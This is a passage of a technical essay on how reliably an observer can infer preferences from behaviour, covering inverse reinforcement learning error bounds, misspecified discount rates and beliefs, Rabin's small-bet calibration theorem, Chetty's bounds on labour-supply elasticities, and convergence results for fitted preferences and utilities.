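The rate also depends on how many situations the observer must learn about. In a continuous world, each state may occur only once, so the observer has to assume that values vary smoothly between similar states. If *d* numbers describe the state and the values have *k* degrees of smoothness (roughly, *k* derivatives), *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error falls approximately as

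N^( −2k / (2k + d) )

With k = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data if one number describes the state, and about 3,200 times as much if ten numbers do. A matching lower bound shows that no method can have a faster rate in general. The upper bound also assumes that the best action in any state is better than the worst by at most a fixed amount, which keeps every action's probability above some minimum.

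These results assume that the observer can adjust for shaping exactly, which requires knowing how the environment works. When the observer has to approximate the environment as well, the bound gains several terms. One of them multiplies the approximation error by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 when the discount rate γ is 0.9 and 198 when it is 0.99.

A simpler kind of reward removes the dependence on smoothness. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and scenery. The observer estimates the weights from *n* complete runs of the task. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/*n* once *n* is large enough, and that no method can improve on this rate when the environment is deterministic and the model of the agent is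 correct.

The measure of error gives each combination of weights an importance equal to the curvature of the function the algorithm minimises. Curvature is high where changing the weights would noticeably worsen the fit to the agent's behaviour, and low where it would make little difference. The theorem holds only if there is some curvature for every combination, and the number of runs required grows as the lowest curvature approaches zero.

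For example, suppose a driver chooses between two roads almost evenly, α = 1, and the only unknown is the weight she puts on scenery. If the roads' scenery scores differ by 1, the observer needs about 400 choices to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1. If the scores differ by 0.01, the observer needs about 4 million. The curvature is 0.25 in the first case and 0.000025 in the second. An error of 10 in the estimated weight reduces the fit no more in the second case than an error of 0.1 does in the first.

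Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, near the right answer, this measure of error is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the KL divergence between the resulting behaviours. So if the error is small by this measure, the inferred objective predicts behaviour well in the same task. Weights that hardly affect behaviour in that task could still be far off, and they could matter a great deal in another task.

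For some purposes the observer doesn't need the reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities in its place. As in Rawat and Rust's example, this substitute differs from the true reward only by shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same.

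Their method first estimates such a difference from the fitted policy, then adds a correction that removes most of the bias from the fitting. The typical error falls as 1/√n, and the observer gets a valid confidence interval. The theory requires that every action's probability stay above some positive minimum and that the estimates of the policy and the environment improve fast enough as the data grow.

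When the choices are nearly even, it is sensible to report a confidence interval. If the commuter takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of 10,000 mornings, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in reward runs from about −0.035/β to +0.043/β. The interval includes zero, so the observer knows that the record is not enough to tell which road the commuter prefers.

But the interval allows only for sampling error, so if the model is slightly wrong, more data can make the observer more certain of the wrong preference. If the flood closes the river road on one morning in 250, a record of 10 million mornings would give an interval from about −0.005/β to −0.003/β, which excludes the true value of +0.004/β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound holds even when the model of the agent is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones.

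## Small errors about how the agent discounts the future or sees the world

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour leaves out how strongly the agent discounts the future, what it expects each action to lead to, and which options it had. An observer has to supply these facts, and Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors about the first two can lead the observer to a badly wrong objective.

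### A slightly wrong discount rate

One of their examples has three states. The agent can go from the first state directly to the last or detour through the middle one. Suppose going directly gives a reward of 0.8, while the detour gives 0 on its first step and 2 on its second. With a discount rate of 0.90, the detour is worth 0 + 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent takes it.

Now add 900 to the first step of the detour and take 1,000 from the second.

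| Objective | Direct | Detour, first step | Detour, second step | Detour's value at 0.90 | Detour's value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.82 |
| Altered | 0.8 | 900 | −998 | 1.8 | −8.18 |

The change gives the agent an extra reward of 900 now and takes away 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, a loss of 1,000 on the next step is equivalent to a loss of exactly 900 now, so the two cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss is equivalent to 910 now, and the net loss of 10 is enough to make going direct the better choice. This kind of change is called potential shaping, here with a potential of 1,000 in the middle state.

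Suppose the agent has the original objective and discounts at 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. At 0.90 both objectives favour the detour by the same margin, so the observer cannot tell them apart from any record of behaviour. If the observer chooses the altered one and an assistant then pursues it with the correct discount rate, the assistant will take the direct route. A smaller error can have the same effect if the loan is larger, such as borrowing 90,000 and repaying 100,000 when the observer assumes 0.90 and the true rate is 0.9001.

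The general theorem covers every behavioural model in which shaping at the assumed discount rate leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard models. It holds for any reward function, as long as the agent's action affects what happens next in at least one state. If the observer's discount rate differs at all from the agent's, the model is not ε-robust to the error for any ε below 0.5, the distance between having preferences and having none.

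The theorem holds whichever discount rate one uses to measure the distance between objectives. If that rate differs from the observer's, the observer cannot distinguish a loan that is neutral at the observer's rate from its reverse, in which the agent lends instead of borrowing, yet these two objectives are opposites at the measuring rate. If the measuring rate is the observer's own, it must differ from the agent's. Two agents with opposite objectives can then behave identically, and the observer infers the same objective for both. Since their true objectives are at distance 1 from each other, the inferred objective must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

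A wrong discount rate changes the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones, so it can change how the inferred rewards rank policies. An error about the noise level β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking stays the same, as Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### How people discount

Observers are unlikely to know a person's discount rate to two decimal places, and Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates cover a fairly wide range. People may not even have a single discount rate. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a single rate does. In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting divides a reward *t* days away by 1 + *kt*, where *k* measures impatience.

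A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, because 110/1.2 is only 92. But she prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, because 110/7.2 is 15.3 and 100/7 is 14.3. No constant daily discount factor fits both choices, since the first requires a factor below 0.909 and the second a factor above it. It is an open question whether a similar theorem holds for observers who assume hyperbolic discounting with a slightly wrong k.

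An essay by Steinhardt and Evans on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning gives an example of an observer who assumes the wrong kind of discounting. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to infer how much she values finishing. An optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never. Alice puts it off each day until the last. A hyperbolic discounter might do this because work feels much worse today than tomorrow, while delaying a distant reward by one more day barely reduces its value.

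They ran Bayesian inference with two models. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it required. When she did finish, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

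### A slightly wrong picture of the world

The second theorem concerns how likely actions are to lead to different outcomes. A mistake about these probabilities works like a bet instead of a loan. Suppose an observer believes that a bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time, and that a passenger expects a reward of 4 from taking it. Now suppose that taking the bus also involves a bet, in which the passenger loses 160 if the bus is punctual and wins 640 if it is late. The bet is fair at the assumed odds, because 0.8 × 160 = 0.2 × 640, so it doesn't affect the passenger's choices. But if the bus is actually punctual 81 per cent of the time, the bet loses 8 on average, and the expected reward from taking the bus falls from 4 to −4.

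This is outcome redistribution, and the theorem applies to every model in which redistribution at the assumed probabilities leaves behaviour unchanged, which again includes the three standard models. If the observer's probabilities differ from the agent's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for any discount rate and any probabilities used to measure distance. A difference for one action in one state is enough, because one objective can then depend mainly on taking that action as often as possible and another on taking it as rarely as possible.

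Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent can press up, down, left or right. The edges wrap around, so moving off one side brings the agent back on the other. If moves are reliable, the agent goes where it presses. If they are slippery, pressing right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other buttons work in the same way. The following two reward functions show the effect:

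| Move | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, pressing right earns an average of 1 under both objectives, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 both equal 1. Pressing left earns an average of −1 under both, and pressing up or down earns 0, so two agents with these objectives behave identically. On the reliable grid there are no diagonal moves, so the first agent presses right and the second presses left. An observer who watches the second agent on the slippery grid but believes that moves are reliable will conclude that it likes moving straight right, when it likes that least of the four straight moves.

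The rewards in this table are small because the error is large. If only one move in a hundred slipped, the second objective would need a reward of 199 for a diagonal move to the right to produce the same match.

An observer can often detect such an error by watching what happens. Anyone who sees the agent press right and slide diagonally will know that the grid is slippery. The agent's own expectations are harder to check. Its behaviour depends on the probabilities it plans with, and if these differ from the real ones, even an observer who has measured the real ones perfectly will infer the objective from the wrong probabilities.

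### Would realistic rewards allow the reversal?

In the loan example, the reversal depends on two large rewards that nearly cancel. Limiting the size of rewards and preferring simple ones might therefore help prevent such reversals.

Limiting the size of rewards reduces the damage. At a discount rate of 0.90, the detour's return is 1 higher than the direct route's. Raising the rate to 0.91 changes this margin by 0.01 times the reward for the second step, so the preference can reverse only if that reward is below −100. If rewards must stay between −10 and 10, the margin changes by at most 0.1. The limit protects less in longer tasks, because the changes add up. If the task never ends, then even with this limit, moving from 0.90 to 0.91 can change a policy's total return by up to about 11, and moving from 0.99 to 0.991 can change it by up to about 111.

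The theorem still applies when rewards are limited, however, because one can shrink the loan. Suppose going direct pays nothing. One agent gets 0.9 and then −1 from the detour, and another gets −0.9 and then 1. At a discount factor of 0.90, both are indifferent. At 0.91, the first prefers going direct by 0.01 and the second prefers the detour by 0.01, so their objectives are at distance 1 from each other. To rule out a reversal in this environment, the observer would have to assume both that rewards are small and that preferences are not too weak, for example that rewards are at most 10 and that the agent prefers one route by at least 0.2. As with noisy choice, the observer would need some reason to believe this.

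An observer who prefers simple rewards will not invent loans. If the observer chooses the smallest numbers that make the detour better by 1, the rewards are 0.36 and 0.32 for the two steps of the detour and −0.36 for going direct. With a discount rate of 0.91 instead of 0.90, the margin is still 1.00. But the agent's real objective may contain something like a loan. A student who gives up a salary to train for a better job accepts a large loss now for a slightly larger gain later. The observer can infer only the small difference from her behaviour, and the simplest explanation may leave out both the loss and the gain. Skalse and Abate point out more generally that removing the troublesome pairs of reward functions could avoid both theorems, but the observer has to be sure that the true reward function is still among those that remain.

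Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action stops it from varying with the action's outcome. But potential shaping, which gives the agent reward early and takes it back later, can still cause errors when the observer has the wrong transition probabilities. To leave behaviour unchanged, the early reward must depend on how likely the agent is to reach the state where it is taken back. If that state has a potential of 1,000 and the observer's estimate of the probability of reaching it is one percentage point too low, then with γ = 0.9 the value of the action is wrong by 9.

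Even when the observer knows what form the reward takes, assuming the wrong discount rate can matter a lot. Suppose the only unknown is how much a student values passing an exam, and the observer can infer from her behaviour what passing is worth to her today. To find its full value, the observer has to undo the discounting. If she discounts at 0.99 per day and the observer assumes 0.98, the inferred value is 1 per cent too high when the exam is tomorrow, 11 per cent too high when it is ten days away, and 2.8 times the true value when it is 100 days away. A small change in the assumed rate can therefore change the inferred value a lot, but the error shrinks continuously to zero as the assumed rate approaches hers.

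Some evidence suggests that practice is closer to this case than to the worst case. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but making the models less wrong could reduce those errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove, under stronger assumptions, that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The two theorems rule out a guarantee for all reward functions, but they don't establish how often a reversal happens.

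### Options the agent did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who wants peanuts. The shop sells an expensive, flashy packet and a cheap, dull one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If a robot records the purchase correctly and its only mistake is to assume that she saw both packets, it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

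Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a robot being wrong about which routes a person could choose from. They simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids, each containing a goal and some lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred their objective from that choice while assuming a different set. The researchers then compared this robot with one that knew the real set, scoring both by the person's true reward.

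Across 24 cases for each type of error, the median loss was zero for every type, because the mistaken belief usually didn't change the robot's best route. The average losses differed much more. Losses were by far the worst when the best route was unavailable to the person, and the routes the person had and the routes the robot thought they had each included some that the other lacked. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice was the worst for their true objective of all the routes the robot thought they had, so the robot inferred nearly the opposite objective.

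Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors do no harm on average. Their theorem assumes that the person would choose the same route from either set, and that swapping the person's set with the robot's gives an equally likely combination. The swap turns every loss into an equal gain. A mistaken robot can gain because it sometimes becomes more confident of the truth than its evidence justifies.

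Real errors may well lack this symmetry. In the peanut example, the shopper overlooks an option that the robot considers, and the reverse may not be as common. Freedman and colleagues tested one such bias, in which people consider only routes that end at the goal because they take "goal" to mean the end of the journey. In their example, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The simulated person didn't consider it and took a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that she had rejected the better route, so it inferred a badly wrong objective and performed much worse.

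### Information and plans the observer missed

People also act on what they know, which may differ from what the observer thinks they know. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk, not a drink. An assistant acting on this inference might suggest more walks instead of telling her that the café was closed. Observing more trips may not correct the mistake, because she may keep getting the hours wrong. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

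Long-term plans cause a related problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands the plan perfectly will be right every day, but one who knows the goal and wrongly expects her to take two days off will be right on only 98, so the wrong objective predicts better. The difference matters if a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, because she would take it and the first observer would expect her to keep working.

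The two objectives are hard to tell apart because of reward shaping. Moving the reward from the goal to each day of progress towards it can leave every choice unchanged, so the agent's behaviour on ordinary working days provides almost no evidence about where the reward lies.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that predictive accuracy reliably identifies a person's true objective. They accept that it is reasonable to expect the correct objective to predict the details of behaviour better, since a student who enjoyed reading for its own sake would read different pages from one who was preparing for an exam. But they cite models of language that predicted each word from the few before it, and that did better than models built around grammatical structure, although the latter seemed closer to how language works. An observer who selects objectives by predictive accuracy could similarly choose the wrong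 one.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

The difficulty in all these cases is that behaviour depends on both what the agent wants and what it believes. Rawat and Rust, in their survey of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning, conclude that behaviour alone cannot determine the discount rate, the rewards and the beliefs together. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, the observer would have to infer the rewards, one discount rate and 360 probabilities that describe what the agent expects to happen, all from the 30 free numbers in a policy.

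Economists usually deal with beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities, so the observer can estimate them from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling the world make it implicitly. Suppose a passenger gets 5 from a punctual bus and 0 from a late one, and wrongly believes that the bus is punctual half the time. The bus is then worth 2.5 to her. An observer who knows that it is punctual 80 per cent of the time, and assumes she knows this too, will infer that punctuality is worth only about 3.1 to her. If she learns the real figure, she will value the bus at 4, but the observer will still predict 2.5.

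Researchers can also infer beliefs from known preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the possible beliefs, they then inferred how players thought the direction of their serve affected their chances. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs would have had to attribute the same serves to preferences that the players probably did not have, such as a liking for one side of the court.

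Few settings have an objective as clear as winning a game. Elsewhere, predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car trained on city traffic could learn rewards that mix up what drivers want with how that traffic behaves, and then drive badly in the countryside. They also give evidence that the approach can work when the assumptions are approximately right. For example, Todd and Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and used it to accurately predict how the treatment group would respond.

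Rawat and Rust find little work on how to tell whether people act suboptimally because of false beliefs or because they cannot work out the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem shows that estimating the agent's errors and objective together from the same record of behaviour does not solve this problem in general.

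## Small bets and small frictions in economics

A bank might ask a saver about a $100 bet and use her answer to decide how to invest her pension. Extrapolating from small stakes to large ones can lead the bank to infer a very different objective from a minor difference in behaviour.

### From a small bet to a large one

Suppose the saver can take a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. She would gain $5 on average, but many people would refuse the bet. The standard explanation is expected utility theory, in which each level of wealth has a utility and she picks the option with the highest average utility. Her utility function is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing $100 can lower her utility more than gaining $110 would raise it.

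Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this explanation has absurd consequences. If the saver would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

To see why, let *r* be the utility she would lose by becoming $100 poorer. Since she refuses the bet, a gain of $110 is worth at most *r*. If she were already $110 richer, she would still refuse, so the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she gained. By concavity, that last $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and all the money in the world is worth at most

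r · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r

Losses grow in the same way. The first $100 costs her *r*, and by concavity the second costs at least as much. If she were already $200 poorer, she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 must hurt at least as much as regaining $110 would help. That $110 consists of the second $100 she lost and a tenth of the first, so the third $100 costs at least 1.1r. Repeating the argument raises the cost of each $100 by at least 10 per cent for every $200 lost. A loss of $1,000 then costs at least

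2r · (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2r

which is more than any gain can be worth. The same calculation for smaller losses gives the figures that Rabin published for this bet:

| Possible loss | Utility lost, at least | She refuses even if the possible gain is |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 4.2r | $550 |
| $600 | 6.6r | $990 |
| $800 | 9.3r | $2,090 |
| $1,000 | 12.2r | unlimited |

These figures are conservative because the argument uses rough bounds at several steps. If her utility function is exponential and only just concave enough for her to refuse the small bet, she will not risk more than about $763, however large the possible gain.

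Someone who accepts the small bet at every level of wealth may value every dollar equally. If another person always refuses it, the observer has to infer that once she is $9,900 richer, another $110 is worth less than a five-thousandth as much to her as the first $110 was. Yet their choices differ by only $5 per bet on average. Even a person who refuses to risk $100 to gain $101 at every level of wealth must refuse to risk $10,000 for any gain.

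Rabin concluded that the behavioural model is wrong, not that people have such preferences, because a concave utility of wealth is an "utterly implausible" explanation for refusing small bets.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the saver may not refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Suppose a dollar is worth 1.11 units of utility to her below her present wealth and 1 unit above it. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, since she could lose 111 units or gain 110, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,120. We can therefore infer almost nothing about large bets from a single refusal. But this saver would start accepting the small bet as soon as she became $10 richer or poorer, which is hard to believe of anyone whose bank balance changes every week.

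Even if she refuses the small bet only until she is $10,000 richer, the gain needed to persuade her to risk $1,000 is finite but at least about $718,000. The observer therefore needs to know over what range of wealth she would refuse the small bet, and cannot learn this from a record of one person at one level of wealth.

Another reply is that people may care about gains and losses instead of final wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006), which has the same main title as Rabin's paper, summarises the dispute. Cox and Sadiraj argued that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income, where utility depends on the amount won or lost. If a dollar lost from her current wealth always counts 1.11 times as much as a dollar gained, the saver refuses the small bet at every level of wealth and still accepts many large ones.

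This breaks the link between small bets and large ones, but the observer now has to know what the saver counts as a loss. Suppose she has just received $100 and regards it as hers. She refuses an even chance of losing it or gaining $110. If she instead has to choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of nothing or $210, she sees only gains and takes the gamble. The possible final wealth is the same in both cases, so no ranking of final wealth can explain both choices.

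Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories that replace expected utility, so abandoning it is not enough by itself to avoid them. The argument does not apply to the saver because she measures outcomes from her present position.

She may also be considering the bet together with other risks. If she maximises the expected utility of wealth and refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, Rabin's argument still applies, because her average utility over the other risks is itself a concave function of the wealth she adds to them.

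But if she cares about gains and losses, other risks can reverse her choice. Suppose she already faces an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000. If she considers the two risks together, the small bet adds an average of 5 units if she has won the $1,000 and 5.55 units if she has lost it, so she accepts the bet. Her refusal makes sense only if she considers the small bet alone. An observer who doesn't know which risks she considered could attribute her refusal to a much stronger dislike of losses than she has.

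### When mistakes are cheap

Inference can also be unreliable when the stakes are all small, because payoffs are nearly flat close to the best choice. Suppose a worker's ideal week is 40 hours and the elasticity of his labour supply is 0.33, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in his hourly pay after tax raises his ideal hours by 0.33 per cent. If he works a fraction φ more or less than his ideal, the cost as a share of his earnings is approximately

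φ² / (2ε)

where ε is the elasticity. Working three hours too many or too few therefore costs him less than 1 per cent of his earnings. If his pay changes by 10 per cent and he doesn't adjust his hours at all, he loses only 0.17 per cent. He may well not bother, and an observer who assumes that he always works his ideal hours will infer an elasticity of zero.

Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, calculates which elasticities are possible when people make such mistakes. The method does not require the observer to know whether a mistake comes from habit, inattention or the cost of changing jobs. It assumes only that the average loss is at most a fraction δ of what people spend or earn. People can then be as far from their ideal as

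φ = √(2εδ)

With an elasticity of 1, a tolerated loss of 1 per cent allows a deviation of about 14 per cent, and a tolerated loss of 0.1 per cent still allows a deviation of 4.5 per cent.

Economists usually estimate an elasticity by comparing behaviour before and after a price change. In the worst case, people are as far as possible above their ideal at one price and as far as possible below it at the other. The true elasticity ε and the observed elasticity ε̂ therefore satisfy

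|ε̂ − ε| ≤ 2√(2εδ) / Δ

where Δ is the change in the logarithm of the price, roughly its percentage change. Solving this for ε when δ is 1 per cent gives the following ranges:

| Price change | True elasticity if the observed one is 0 | True elasticity if the observed one is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0 to 2 | 0.02 to 2.4 |
| 40 per cent | 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.85 |

Large price changes are much more informative than small ones, because people lose more by ignoring them. When people don't respond at all, doubling the price change cuts the highest elasticity consistent with their behaviour to a quarter. Averaging many studies of small changes reduces sampling error but is a poor substitute for a few studies of large changes.

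Chetty applies this to research on taxes and working hours, where economists had settled on an elasticity close to zero. Ignoring the American tax reform of 1986 cost all but the highest earners less than 2 per cent of their income a year. Studies of the reform found a short-run response only among the highest earners, as we would expect if others did not think adjusting was worthwhile.

Each earlier estimate gives a range of possible true elasticities, and Chetty looks for values that lie in every range. Fifteen estimates of how hours and taxable income respond to taxes are all compatible with an elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54 if people tolerate a loss of 1 per cent of their earnings after tax. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between 0.23 and 0.61. The smallest tolerated loss that reconciles all fifteen estimates is 0.5 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.33.

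Mistakes about whether to work at all cost more. Under many American tax changes, people who ignored the change when deciding whether to have a job would lose 5 to 10 per cent of their income. The observed elasticities for this decision are therefore close to the true ones, and they average 0.25. Small frictions may hide changes in hours, which could explain why economists had generally believed that taxes have a much larger effect on whether people work than on how long they work.

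Frictions also help explain why comparisons between countries imply larger elasticities than studies of individuals. People have more time to adjust to lasting differences in tax rates, and once Chetty allows for frictions, the two kinds of estimate agree for hours worked. Frictions do not explain why employment varies so much over the business cycle.

These results depend on the assumed limit on losses. Chetty considers 1 per cent a plausible benchmark, but the data do not determine it. The results also depend on the model of work, which leaves out borrowing limits, uncertainty and the skills people gain by working. The bounds are valid only if that model would be correct without frictions. Even so, they show that a single elasticity estimated by assuming no frictions could be badly wrong, even if frictions lead people to give up less than 1 per cent of their earnings.

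### Fitting preferences to more and more choices

An observer who can run experiments doesn't have to extrapolate from small bets, because she can also offer large ones. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers a person one pair of options after another and, after each choice, fits a preference that agrees with every choice so far. They study whether the fitted preferences converge to the true one.

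To define convergence, they treat a preference as the set of all pairs (x, y) for which *x* is at least as good as *y*. The fitted preferences converge to the true one if

- every pair in the true set is the limit of a sequence of pairs taken from the successive fitted sets
- whenever pairs from infinitely many of the fitted sets approach a limit, that limit is in the true set.

This is called closed convergence. It means that if a person strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the fitted preferences eventually rank everything close enough to *x* above everything close enough to *y*.

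Convergence can fail even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose someone chooses between sums of money from $0 to $1 and always takes the larger sum, but the experimenter never offers $0. After any number of choices, the smallest sum offered is still above $0. A preference fits every choice if it treats $0 as equal to $1, falls steeply to its lowest point just below that smallest sum, and then rises all the way to $1. As the experiment continues, the low point moves towards $0, but the fitted preference still treats $0 and $1 as the two best options.

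*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of this work, shows an even more complete failure. Whatever the person's true preference over bundles of goods, the experimenter can choose fitted preferences that agree with all the observed choices but converge to total indifference. With sums of money, for example, a fitted utility function could swing between its highest and lowest values in every gap between the sums already offered. As the gaps shrink, every sum has sums of the highest and lowest utility ever closer to it, and in the limit no sum ranks above any other.

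Chambers and colleagues describe this as a kind of discontinuity. Choices between all the options in a suitable infinite list determine any continuous preference exactly, but a finite record of choices, however long, is also consistent with preferences that are completely wrong.

Their remedy is to restrict the preferences that the experimenter may fit. Chambers and colleagues prove that the fitted preferences converge to the true one, whichever the experimenter picks at each stage, under these conditions:

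- The options offered eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually offers every pair of them.
- Every candidate preference is locally strict. This means that whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there are options arbitrarily close to *x* and *y* for which the first is strictly better.
- The set of candidates is closed, so that a limit of candidate preferences is also a candidate.

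The set of options must also satisfy a technical condition, which holds for bundles of goods and for lotteries over a fixed list of prizes. Local strictness rules out whole regions of indifference. In the money example, the fitted preferences are all locally strict but their limit is not, so the set of all locally strict preferences is not closed.

One way to satisfy the conditions is to assume that people prefer more money to less, or more of every good to less. A fitted preference then cannot rise and fall between the options already offered. If a person prefers *x* to *y*, the experimenter will eventually offer something slightly worse than *x* against something slightly better than *y*. The choice between these two also settles how *x* compares with *y*. We cannot make this assumption when people disagree about which options are better, as families do about schools.

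Expected utility theory also satisfies the conditions if one excludes total indifference. The earlier commuters, with rewards of (0, 9, 10) and (9, 0, 10) for town, river and train, make almost identical ordinary journeys. If an experimenter offers them either the river road or a coin toss between the town road and the train, the first takes the river road and the second takes the coin toss.

An experimenter who assumes expected utility needs to test only part of the range of lotteries and can infer the rest. That inference relies on the theory, as does the step from small bets to large ones in Rabin's theorem. An experimenter who assumes only that people prefer more to less has to test more varied choices, but can discover that expected utility is wrong.

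Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. The experimenter now draws the pairs at random and fits the preference that the fewest choices contradict. This preference converges to the true one if the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one and exact ties almost never come up. The experimenter doesn't need to know how likely mistakes are.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small perturbations. Convergence means that any one person's record eventually becomes long enough, but the record may have to be enormously long if the person chooses almost at random. To guarantee one number of choices that is enough for everyone, Chambers and colleagues add a condition that excludes people who are arbitrarily close to choosing at random. Even then, the guaranteed number grows very fast as the permitted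 error shrinks. For lotteries over three prizes, when mistakes become steadily more likely as two lotteries get closer in value, halving the permitted error multiplies the number by about a million. The number is only an upper limit, so real experiments may need far fewer choices.

### From preferences to utilities

Many utility functions can represent the same preference, so knowing a person's preferences does not tell us which utility function they have. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the utilities can converge to the wrong function even when the preferences are exactly right.

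Suppose a person's utilities for three prizes are 0, 1 and 2. An analyst who requires the squares of the reported utilities to sum to 1 reports 0.567, 0.577 and 0.587. These numbers rank all lotteries over the prizes correctly, because they are the true utilities multiplied by 0.01 and increased by 0.567. The analyst can keep reducing the multiplier and adjusting the constant, and the ranking will stay correct. But the reported utilities will approach 0.577 for every prize, which would mean the person is indifferent among all three. The same problem arose with the commuters whose rewards were 10.002 and 9.998.

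A better way to standardise the utilities is to fix the ends of the scale. Chambers and colleagues give the lowest possible payment a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. They prove that if a person never prefers an obviously worse lottery, and the fitted preferences converge, then the utilities converge too. This also holds when the payments depend on uncertain events, such as the weather. If the person maximises expected utility, the analyst can then recover both the person's utility of money and their beliefs about those events.

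Another option is to report a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a person considers as good as a given lottery. Certainty equivalents also converge when the preferences do, as long as the person always prefers a larger sure payment to a smaller one. They are also in dollars, so an error in them is easy to interpret.

Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for choices between bundles of goods when people make mistakes. They define a bundle's utility as the quantity *u* for which *u* of every good would be as good as the bundle. If these utilities change at a limited rate as the bundle changes, and the set of candidate preferences is not too rich, the error has an upper limit that shrinks as more choices are recorded. Halving this limit takes about 16 times as many choices with two goods, and about 1,000 times as many with five.

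The result also requires the probability of choosing the better bundle to stay above one half by a fixed margin, however slight the preference. Boltzmann choice violates this condition because its probabilities approach one half as two options become equally good.

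## When similar behaviour does imply a similar objective

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a small error can badly mislead an observer, but not that it usually does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred objective, but that under certain conditions it cannot.

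They assume that the observer knows the form of the reward function and must infer only one or more numbers in it, θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. The error in the model is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the predicted ones. The error in the objective is the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

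### A record that misleads

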